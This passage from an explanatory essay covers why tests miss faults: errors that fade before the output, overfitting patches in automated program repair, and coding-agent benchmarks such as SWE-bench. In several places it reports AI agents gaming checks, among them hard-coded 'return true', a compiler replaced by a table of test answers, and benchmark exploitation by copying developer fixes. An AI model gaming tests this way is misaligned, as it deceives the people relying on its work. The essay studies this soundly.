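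In their example, a program should add 2 to x but multiplies it by 3. If the result is positive, the program takes the remainder after division by 4. For x=4, the correct intermediate value is 6 and the faulty one is 12, so the program returns 0 when it should return 2. For x=5, the values are 7 and 15, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. The fault affects the output for every positive even number and for no positive odd number, so a suite of only positive odd numbers would never detect it.

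The remainder operation hides the error because it turns many different inputs into the same output. Most operations do this to some extent, which is also why changes deep in a GP tree often have no effect. *Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) gives the example of a sum of 100, which doesn't show whether the computer added 99 and 1 or 98 and 2. In a tree without side effects, a difference that disappears at one node can't reappear above it.

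Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how quickly such differences disappear in evolved programs. The programs had to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. Langdon evolved ten populations of 50,000 trees for 1,000 generations and took one tree from each. These trees ranged from 771 to 131,159 nodes, and five of them reproduced all 20 numbers exactly.

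Langdon then replaced the value of one node at a time with a random whole number while the trees ran. Langdon did this for all 487,186 nodes in the ten trees on each of the 20 tests, making 9,743,720 replacements. The final output was unchanged in 99.7% of cases. Adding 1 to the original value instead gave very similar results.

The average comes mostly from the large trees, where almost every node is far from the root. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of nodes could change the output on at least one test. In one tree with 53,305 nodes, 0.032% could, or about 17 nodes. The 99.7% figure therefore partly reflects bloat and doesn't apply to programs of every size.

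Distance from the root is a more useful measure. Disturbances died away roughly exponentially as they moved up the tree, at rates between exp(−depth/5) and exp(−depth/3). At an intermediate rate of exp(−0.3 × depth), about 22% would cross five levels and about 1% fifteen. At the slowest measured rate, exp(−depth/5), about 5% would cross fifteen.

Langdon traced where disturbances stopped, using only those that stopped at the same node on all 20 tests. Of the disturbances that added 1, a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at a function that returns the tree's answer to an earlier test, or a default value if the requested test number is invalid. An invalid number usually stayed invalid when disturbed, so the function returned the same default. Both mechanisms can stop a huge disturbance as easily as a small one.

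In the multiplexer run, Langdon found that over the 500 generations after the population's first perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code below a branch with a constant output. A few of these children still failed a test, because new code inside the branch could occasionally make its output vary again. Replacing the whole branch with its constant value would have been safe.

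### From evolved trees to ordinary software

The fading also occurs in code that has not gone through selection. In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon and colleagues generated ten random arithmetic expressions of 25,001 nodes each, using only addition and multiplication. They replaced one random part of each expression and compared the results on 1,001 inputs. In nine of the ten cases, the change made no difference to any result. The exception was a change 47 levels below the root, while the others were at least 142 levels down. It changed only 26 of the 1,001 results, and the average difference was tiny.

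In one of the nine cases, the team replaced a single x with an expression of 67 nodes, which changed the value at that point by about 1 on average. Two levels up, a multiplication reduced the difference to about 0.0001. Adding larger numbers then rounded the difference away on some inputs, and after 113 levels it had disappeared on all of them. Changes in these expressions typically took about 100 levels to vanish, far more than in the Fibonacci trees. How quickly changes fade depends on the operations, so we can't apply the exponential formula from one kind of program to another.

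Langdon and colleagues suggest that nested function calls in ordinary software resemble the levels of a tree. This helps explain why programmers test small units separately, before an error has passed through many calls. A tree has only one output, but an ordinary program may also write to files, databases and the screen. An error may reach one of these through far fewer calls than it would take to reach the final result, and a test that checks that output could detect it.

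Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Attraction*, ran a similar experiment on ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines. In each run, they changed one value once, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching a true-or-false value, and checked whether the final output was fully correct. It was correct in 67.76% of the 2,917,701 runs.

After 1 was added, the share of correct outputs ranged from 29% for MD5, which turns a message into a short fingerprint, to 94% for a program that detects edges in images. Switching true-or-false values did more damage, with the share averaging 37% across the ten programs and falling below 1% for three of them.

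Some of the disturbances faded because the program discarded information. In MD5, for example, a later step dropped the lowest digits of a number, and a small change was lost with them. Others did not affect correctness because the program could reach the right answer in more than one way. Quicksort repeatedly divides a list around a chosen element, and the list ends up sorted whichever element it chooses. The 67.76% figure therefore measures tolerance of disturbances in general, and fading errors account for only part of that tolerance. Danglot and colleagues also left the code unchanged, whereas a real fault can take effect every time the faulty line runs.

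Jahangirova and colleagues instead studied 386 real faults from six Java projects. For each faulty method (a named unit of code), they generated up to about 1,000 tests that ran the faulty lines. They compared the internal values of the faulty and repaired versions step by step. In 258,372 runs, they found no case in which a wrong value appeared inside a method and disappeared before reaching its output. The fault was visible outside the method in 53.8% of runs, and in the rest they found no difference in the internal values.

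This is strong evidence against applying the 99.7% figure to ordinary methods. Many real faults had little chance to fade. In about 35% of the methods, the repair changed what the method returned or added a condition that made it return or stop early. When the team planted artificial faults in a sample of methods, errors faded before reaching the output in about 3.7% of runs, so artificial faults seem to fade more often than real ones. Earlier studies had reported much higher rates, from about 10% to 78%, mostly for artificial faults, though the 78% came from only 12 real faults in C code.

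The zero may be an undercount. Jahangirova and colleagues didn't compare values inside loops, so they could have missed errors that appeared and disappeared there. They also studied bugs that developers had already found and fixed. Developers are less likely to find a fault whose effects almost always disappear, so the sample may underrepresent the faults that are hardest to detect.

Errors failed to reach the output more often when Jahangirova and colleagues tested a complete program. They ran faulty versions of the Closure Compiler, a tool that shortens JavaScript code, on thousands of real files and compared the output with that of the repaired versions. In 60 of the 528 runs that reached a faulty method (11.4%), an error occurred but didn't appear in the output. These runs came from only four of the 22 bugs that the files triggered, and a single bug accounted for 41 of them, so the rate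 could be quite different in another program.

The direction of the result still fits the theory, because an error has more chances to disappear in a whole program than in one method. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate results when testing complete systems. This advice is relevant to scenarios like StrongDM's, which can miss an error in an earlier step if they judge only the final outcome, even when the faulty code ran and produced a wrong value.

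## Programs that fit the tests and miss the task

Tests can miss a fault because its effect disappears before it reaches the output or, more simply, because no test contains an input on which the program goes wrong. Researchers in automated program repair, who build tools that fix bugs without a programmer, have studied this second problem for more than a decade. They call a change to existing code a patch. A patch is plausible if the changed program passes a given test suite, and correct if the changed program does what it should on every input. An overfitting patch is plausible but incorrect, so the changed program is in the passing set but outside the specification set.

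Running the tests shows whether a patch is plausible, but correctness is much harder to establish because few projects write down their whole specification. Researchers use substitutes for that specification, such as a second test suite, the developer's own fix or the opinion of someone who knows the software, and all of these can be wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues audited 33 studies of the subject in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (2026). In one of those studies, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

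### Repairs that deleted functionality

GenProg, a prominent early repair tool, uses genetic programming to breed patches. It starts with a faulty program and a test suite that the program partly fails. It chooses where to edit based on which statements the failing tests run, then deletes statements or copies in others from elsewhere in the program. The idea is that a programmer who got some logic wrong in one place has probably got it right in another. A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes, and the run ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

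GenProg is a system that generates patches automatically, and its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that for 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals that it finished without reporting an error. For the other 18 defects, GenProg had produced at least one plausible patch, meaning one that gave the right output on all the test inputs, but it had produced a correct patch for only two of them.

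Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches removed functionality, with the same effect as a single deletion or a single inserted `return` or `exit`. If a feature fails one test and no other test depends on it, removing the feature is an easy way to pass. Some of the patches removed safety checks, and some introduced new buffer overflows, a common kind of security hole.

To see how much GenProg's search contributed, the team built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, so it did slightly better than GenProg even though it cannot write new logic. The number of defects with a passing patch was clearly a poor measure of how well a tool repairs programs.

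Better tests eliminated the incorrect patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added a test that exposed each incorrect patch and ran GenProg again on those defects. It found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not generate most of the correct patches. A later system could have expressed correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could generate only three of those. Another is that most of the defects had a single failing test. A candidate either passed that test or scored no better than the original program, so the fitness score could not guide the search toward a fix.

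A repair tool that can make more kinds of changes has more correct patches to find, but also more wrong ones. In experiments by Long and Rinard with two later repair systems, described by Wu and colleagues, plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool stopped at an early plausible patch, it found fewer correct repairs after its search space was enlarged.

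### Repairs checked against a second test suite

Qi and colleagues had to examine patches one by one. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting automatically by giving each program two test suites. The study used 778 faulty versions of six small programs, written by students in a first course in C. The course instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. The other came mostly from a tool that generates tests to cover every branch of a model solution.

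GenProg's patches had to pass the instructor's tests to be accepted, and the team then ran the accepted patches on the held-out generated tests. The median patch passed 75% of these, and the mean was 68.7%. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, the patch was as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests. Removing surplus code from the patches did not affect overfitting, so overfitting seems to be separate from bloat. The students' own fixes also overfitted.

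One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's function returned nothing when the third number was the median and the second was smaller than the first, but otherwise it worked. For this example the team swapped the test suites, giving GenProg the six generated tests and holding out the instructor's seven. GenProg found a patch that passes all six by returning the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, even if the third is not the median.

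| Input | Median | Student's program | GenProg's patch | Used to select the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no result | 1 | yes |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no result | 6 | no |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8, wrong | no |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2, wrong | no |

The patch passes because 2, 0, 1 is the only generated test in which the second number is smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The student's original program passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the "repaired" one passes five. With a different random seed, GenProg added `return n3` after all the other checks, which gives the right answer for every input. Both patches pass all the generated tests, so selection by those tests does not favor the correct one.

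### The arithmetic of acceptance

The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the candidates as well as the tests. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, all correct candidates pass, and 10% of wrong ones pass too. Of 1,000 candidates, 300 correct ones and 70 wrong ones pass, so about 19% of the accepted candidates are wrong. If only 5% of candidates are correct and the tests are equally strict, 50 correct ones and 95 wrong ones pass, so about 66% of the accepted candidates are wrong.

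In general, if c is the share of candidates that are correct and w is the share of wrong candidates that pass, the wrong share of accepted candidates is:

(1 − c)w / (c + (1 − c)w)

| Correct candidates (c) | Wrong share of accepted candidates, if w = 10% | If w = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 19% | 2% |
| 5% | 66% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

Random edits to a large program are rarely correct repairs, so classical repair tools fall near the bottom of this table. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 plausible patches from the repair tool PraPR, of which researchers labelled 83 correct and the other 96% wrong. On ordinary tasks, a good language model starts much higher in the table, so passing the same tests is far stronger evidence that its code is correct.

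On harder tasks, fewer candidates are correct, so c falls. The share of wrong candidates that pass can also rise, because a larger program has more behaviour that the tests may not cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Held-out tests checked that the features worked together, as the written specification required.

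Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between their pass rates on the visible and held-out tests varied a great deal, but the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed all the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

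Part of this effect comes from how Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark. The shortest tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the longest averaged 54, although the reference programs for the longest tasks were about nine times as large. A team that wrote more tests as its program grew might see a smaller effect. Size also accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

Retrying until a program passes also makes the system more likely to accept a wrong one. On the task where 5% of candidates are correct and 10% of wrong ones pass, a single attempt yields a correct accepted program 5% of the time, a wrong one 9.5% of the time and no accepted program otherwise. If the system makes up to 20 independent attempts and stops at the first pass, it ends with a correct program 33% of the time, a wrong one 63% of the time and nothing 4% of the time. The ratio of correct to wrong programs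 is the same, but most of the cases in which a single attempt would have failed visibly now end with a wrong program that passed the tests.

The ratio also changes across a mixture of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are like this one, and on the other half 30% of candidates are correct. With one attempt per task, 32% of accepted programs are wrong. If the system retries until every task has a passing program, this share rises to 42%, because later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks.

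Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent reads the error messages and adjusts its code. Good feedback can lead it to a correct program or to one that passes only those tests. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and that the largest gaps often widened as the search went on.

### Coding agents and the tests they write

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and an issue (a written bug report or request) and must produce a patch. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the developer's fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked.

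The agent doesn't see the tests for the new behaviour, because in practice an issue seldom comes with any. Many systems therefore have a model write its own test from the issue and keep the patches that pass it. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable these tests are on 449 of the 500 tasks, using two models that are now old. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 (21.8%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's own tests.

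In one example, an administration page displayed the value `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotes instead of double ones. The model's test checked exactly that value, and the model revised its code until it passed. The revised code failed the benchmark's hidden test, which also covered lists, nested values and a value that isn't valid JSON.

Ahmed and colleagues also had the models revise patches that had failed the generated tests, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 of 220 such patches then passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 still failed the benchmark's tests. This raised Claude's overall overfitting rate to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's rose to 35.9%. Of the eight Claude patches that passed both sets of tests, one had been correct before revision. The revisions also broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five solved tasks.

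A failure rate of 14 in 22 is far above the original 21.8%, but this doesn't prove that seeing the tests caused the increase. The first attempt had failed on these tasks, so they were probably harder, and from the arithmetic alone we would expect more wrong programs among them. When the team hid the test and told the model only whether it had passed, 13 of 18 newly passing patches were wrong. When they also withheld hints about where to look, 8 of 14 were wrong. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that hiding a test solves the problem if its result still decides when the model stops. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if its results guide the search, even if the system never sees its code.

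Better tests helped a lot. When Ahmed and colleagues let the models use the benchmark's own tests for the new behaviour, only 5.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's later failed. The failing patches did what the issue asked but broke something that had worked before.

### Closer looks at patches that passed

Patches that pass a benchmark's own tests can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues review an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests. When the auditors ran all of them, 68 of the patches (7.8%) proved faulty. They also compared each patched program with the developer's version on newly generated tests, and 260 patches behaved differently. In total, the auditors had some reason to suspect 283 of the 877 patches (32%), including 45 that both checks caught.

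The auditors inspected 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the input in question. The 32% is therefore not an error rate. Wu and colleagues decline to combine the studies they reviewed into a single rate because the studies used different sets of patches and different definitions of "correct".

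For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or a machine had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected these human patches, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

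The maintainers rejected a patch mainly because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written, so a rejected patch was not necessarily wrong. In METR's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which a passing patch failed at its basic job. With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, many of the remaining objections concerned only code quality. The models had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

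Figures for more recent models mostly measure exploitation of the benchmark rather than overfitting to the tests. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review 3,810 passing runs for signs of exploitation. For some models released in 2026, they confirmed deliberate exploitation on most of the tasks they compared from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of tasks. The share fell steeply in the latest models, and they found none for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the agents that exploited the benchmark had looked up the developer's solution in the project's stored history. A copied solution may well be correct, so the result casts more doubt on the benchmark score than on the program, and the drop doesn't show that overfitting has gone away.

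### Three reasons why a wrong program passes

These studies group together failures that have different causes. The simplest cause is weak tests. The agent tries to do the task but makes a mistake that no test catches. Most of the 68 patches that failed when PatchDiff ran the projects' remaining tests are probably of this kind.

An agent can also misread the task and write good code for the wrong purpose. If the same model then writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into them, and the code will pass. Ahmed and colleagues used one model to write both the code and the tests, and they didn't separate faulty patches from faulty tests. Sometimes the task description could mislead even a careful reader. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit that found a mismatch between the issue and the developer's change in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

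Finally, an agent can write code just to satisfy the checker. StrongDM's agents did this when they wrote `return true`. Zhao and colleagues found that an agent assigned to build a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their expected results. Such a program passes every visible test but can't compile anything else.

It is often hard to tell from the finished code which of these happened. GenProg works without any definition of a median, yet its patch looks tailored to the tests. Zhao and colleagues call their whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. But many of the failures they found were features that worked separately and didn't share data properly, and an honest but careless programmer might produce the same thing. The compiler made of test answers is much clearer evidence of gaming than a database that fails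 on a complicated query.

A record of the agent's work helps. Luo and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. A passing run that didn't meet this standard could still count as unearned, for example if the tests had missed incomplete work. Two of the researchers sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, and agreed on 31. The automatic reviewers matched their verdict on all 31, which is encouraging, though these were presumably the easier cases.

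The right fix depends on why the program misses the task. Extra tests are a good response to ordinary mistakes, but they won't reveal a misreading of the task if their author shares it. An agent that is trying only to pass the tests may hard-code the answers to the new ones too if it can see them.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject a patch that solves the problem, for example by requiring a particular error message or function name that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. So about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, have this flaw even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about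 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

METR found a much lower rate. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the automatic tests on 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked tasks on which models did badly, and bad tests are one reason models do badly. METR's sample is also small.

Some of the 50 patches that Ahmed and colleagues counted as overfitting may have been correct solutions that the benchmark's tests wrongly rejected, and some of the 179 they counted as successes may have had faults that those tests missed. The true overfitting rate could therefore be higher or lower than 21.8%.

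Adding tests can make wrongful rejection more common, especially if the new tests are based on the developer's solution. SWE-ABS, a project described by Wu and colleagues, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The project team checked the new tests and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on incidental details of the developer's patch. After the team corrected or removed these, the stronger suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

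Rejecting correct programs also raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the earlier example, where 5% of candidates were correct, about 66% of accepted programs were wrong. If the tests also reject 40% of the correct candidates, that share rises to 76%. An agent that keeps revising may even abandon a correct solution because it failed a faulty test.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to look for both kinds of error and applies it to 2,265 tasks from a collection called SWE-Gym. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined the tests, but their opinion alone was not enough to count a test as faulty. To show that a test was too strict, they had to write a different fix and run it to confirm that the test rejected it. To show that a test was too weak, they had to find an input on which a passing patch went wrong. The models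 also decided whether the alternative fix was reasonable, which remained a matter of judgement. The researchers then tried to repair faulty tasks, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the description, and 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit.

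## Which of these effects remain when a language model writes the changes

Some of the mechanisms described so far depend on GP making its changes blindly, while others depend only on the tests. To judge which ones carry over to coding agents, we can check whether the conditions each mechanism needs still hold when a language model writes the changes.

Much of the evidence comes from systems that use a language model to generate variation but keep the rest of the GP loop. They maintain a collection of programs, score each one, and prompt the model to write new candidates based on the better ones. An ordinary coding agent works on a single codebase, so these results apply to it only partly.

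### Changes with a purpose

GP crossover replaces a random branch without regard to what it does. A language model processes the code together with a description of the task, and can combine two programs sensibly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, used language models to evolve selection rules, the code with which a GP system chooses parents. Two of these rules judged candidates on small samples of the data, one requiring at least seven data points per sample and the other at least ten. The model combined them into a rule that required at least eight. Random crossover could have copied the seven or the ten, but it does not favor values between them.

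A model can also delete code on purpose. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the edits from 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks into nine types, including pruning. In one pruning edit, the model removed the final phase of a search program and the score rose. The edit also changed several numerical settings, so the deletion may not have caused the improvement. GP crossover can remove a branch too, but only by chance, and it always puts another branch in its place.

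### A preference for familiar forms

Language models also tend to return to the same kinds of program. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) started with a small program that controlled an agent on a grid. They asked a model to change it 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. They used no score or tests, so selection could not have caused any pattern in the results. For each program, they recorded a skeleton, which keeps the arrangement of loops and conditions but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

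Random genetic programming mutation visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons, or program structures, per chain of 300 changes. In 150 chains where the model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the changes, using 50 differently worded prompts, the median chain visited about ten skeletons. Of these chains, 87% visited fewer than 20, so more than 93% of their changes returned to a structure already visited. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its length.

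The number of skeletons visited depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Thirty chains visited an average of 1.7 when prompted for "a small mutation" and 140 when prompted for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with random mutation. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to a single skeleton in its most repetitive chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 in its most varied one. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it, though each combination of model and prompt had only one chain.

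Neutral drift is the build-up of changes that the tests don't reject. When Schulte and colleagues let random edits accumulate in a sorting program, every surviving version ended up 250 edits from the original. But a model that keeps returning to the same few forms may make 250 accepted changes and leave the program close to the original. It then has fewer chances to introduce a fault that the tests miss, and fewer chances to make the kind of accidental repairs that Schulte and colleagues found.

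The code also drifts towards forms that the model favours. If one of those forms is wrong for a particular program and the tests don't detect it, the model may reintroduce the fault after someone removes it. This is an inference, because Gurkan and colleagues compared only the programs' text and structure, not their behaviour, and used one very small language. A coding agent also gets a new task for most changes and often uses reasoning, so it may return to the same forms much less often.

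Systems that do select on scores show signs of circling. In the median run that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. One program repeatedly lost and regained the same setting, a cooling rate of 0.99992. Some matches may be trivial, such as a closing bracket, but unneeded code evidently doesn't always stay deleted.

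### Checking the conditions

The table below compares what each mechanism needs with what a language model does. The judgements in the last column are inferences from how the mechanisms work. No experiment has tested them individually in ordinary software projects.

| Mechanism | What it needs | With a language model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from harmful changes | Many generations of random damage, with rival programs competing to leave working copies | Changes are aimed, and there may be no rivals | Mostly not |
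| Removal bias | Deletions that fail tests more often than additions | Likely in much ordinary software | Yes, in a changed form |
| Greater number of long programs | Proposals spread widely over the possible programs | Proposals cluster around familiar forms | Weakly |
| Crossover bias | Random branch swaps that produce many tiny, useless programs | The model rewrites text and swaps no random branches | No |
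| Errors that fade before the output | Operations that discard information | Depends on the program, whoever wrote it | Yes |
| Neutral drift | Accepted changes that affect untested behaviour | Possible, but changes may return to earlier forms | Yes, less randomly |
| Test overfitting | Tests that leave some required behaviour unchecked | True of almost any practical test suite | Yes, in full |

Useless code protects a GP program because a random change is likely to land in the useless part. A language model chooses where to edit, so if its task is to fix a 20-line function, 180 lines of useless code elsewhere won't make it less likely to edit that function. Protection also takes time to build up. Langdon's populations evolved for thousands of generations, whereas the median best program in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied was six changes from the starting program on mathematical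 tasks and four on programming-contest problems. A company's codebase may go through thousands of changes, but it usually has one current version, so there is no better-protected rival for selection to favour.

Removal bias can occur without a population. Adding a function that nothing calls yet is unlikely to make an existing test fail, while deleting an old one can break any code that relies on it. Suppose a model proposes 100 changes, of which 50 add ten lines each and 50 delete ten lines each. If 90% of the additions and 60% of the deletions pass the tests, the loop accepts 45 additions and 30 deletions. The program grows by 150 lines even though the model proposed equal numbers of additions and deletions.

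A coding agent can search the codebase for calls to a function before deleting it, which should make deletion safer. The size of the bias therefore depends on how well the agent checks and whether anyone asks it to delete code.

The argument that programs grow because more long programs than short ones achieve the same score is much weaker here, since it assumes a search that samples widely among those programs. A model that visits ten structures in 300 steps is far from sampling them evenly. Programs probably still tend to grow somewhat, because there are usually more ways to lengthen a working program than to shorten it.

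A language model may also have a tendency that standard crossover lacks, which is to write more code than it removes. The equation for average program size assumed that crossover adds as much as it takes away. For a model, we can add a term:

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t) + d

As before, the sum is the average size of the selected parents. The new term d is how many lines longer a new program is than its parents, on average. If a model adds two more lines than it removes each generation, programs will grow by 40 lines over 20 generations even if selection does not depend on size.

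### How much the programs grow

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to write increasingly complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes hurt performance. This suggests that d is often positive, although the systems studied also selected code by its score.

Zhang and colleagues measured code growth with and without size control. Each run evolved a population of 20 selection rules for 20 generations. With size control, the prompt asked for at most 30 lines, and the survival step considered both score and length. The team also varied whether the prompt included expert advice about what makes a good selection rule. The table shows the median best score and the length of the code. Higher scores are better.

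| Model | Expert advice | Lines with size control | Lines without | Score with size control | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Without size control, the code was about two to six times as long and scored no better. It also kept growing during the runs, so this is bloat in the genetic programming sense. Each figure comes from only three runs, except the 222 lines, which come from a single run because the others didn't finish within 24 hours. But the code was longer without size control in all four comparisons.

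The experiment doesn't show how much of the growth came from selection and how much from the model's own habits. Ignoring fitness stopped the bloat in Tackett's GP system, but it might not do so with a language model. The results do show that bloat can occur without random crossover. Asking for short code helped, but the median program exceeded the requested 30 lines even with both controls in place.

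Programs grew much less in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, the typical ratio was about 1.0. Each run had only 100 steps, and the most common type of edit was adjusting numbers, which doesn't have to add lines. Some of the growth on mathematical tasks may have been useful, because scores rose too.

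In one case, selection also removed useless code. Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, evolved programs that predict missing links in a network, such as unrecorded friendships. During the run, models proposed features based on signs of the zodiac and the digits of pi, but these had disappeared from the top-scoring programs by the end. The best program, which came from a run with Gemini models, used 24 features, and they found that all of them mattered. The strongest human-designed method in the comparison used 42 features.

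The difference from GP may be that useless features lower the score here. A program that learns from zodiac signs will find false patterns in them and make slightly worse predictions, so a program without them can score higher. An intron in a GP tree doesn't lower the score, and neither does an unused function in ordinary software if the tests check only the output. Coding agents that select code by whether it passes tests are closer to GP in this respect.

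### Overfitting without random edits

Overfitting needs no blind changes, no crossover and no long line of descent. It can happen in a single step.

Pelleriti and colleagues checked this on ten programming-contest problems, which have public tests for use during the search and private tests for the final ranking. For each of 30 combinations of system and problem, they compared the starting program with the best one the search found. The program improved on both sets of tests in nine combinations. It improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones in another nine, and its private result didn't change in the remaining 12. On one problem, two systems both improved on the public tests, but one gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and the other lost 1,610.

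The best selection rule that Zhang and colleagues evolved has a fault that never showed up on the selection data. The rule cuts part of the data into 25 consecutive slices of at least seven rows, so with its default settings it needs more than 168 rows to fill them all. On smaller datasets, some slices are empty, and the rule gives every formula the same infinite error on an empty slice. It breaks the tie by choosing the smallest formula, however badly that formula fits.

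The smallest dataset used for selection had 240 rows, 192 of them for training, so every slice contained data. The rule doesn't crash on an empty slice, which makes the fault easy to miss. The team found it by examining the code closely, and a repaired version did better on datasets of up to 100 rows.

It can also be unclear whether a program has overfitted. Vlaskin and Altmann's best program from a run with Qwen models uses the difference between two nodes' ID numbers to predict whether a link connects them. These numbers carry information in many real networks, and in the artificial ones used for selection, even though they look like arbitrary labels. When the researchers shuffled the IDs, the program's performance on new networks dropped significantly. The program uses a real pattern, but a user could destroy that pattern by renumbering the nodes.

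The best Gemini program did not use the IDs. On 550 networks not used during evolution, it ranked a real missing link above a non-existent one 91% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the best human-designed method tested. The program was selected using only ten varied networks, so a small test suite doesn't always lead to severe overfitting.

### Evolved programs compared with their originals

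*AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of what selection by scores leaves behind in code. It started with human-written programs for five tasks in managing computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. Three evolution systems tried to improve each program, once with GPT-5 and once with Claude Opus 4.6. This produced 30 evolved programs, the highest-scoring one from each run.

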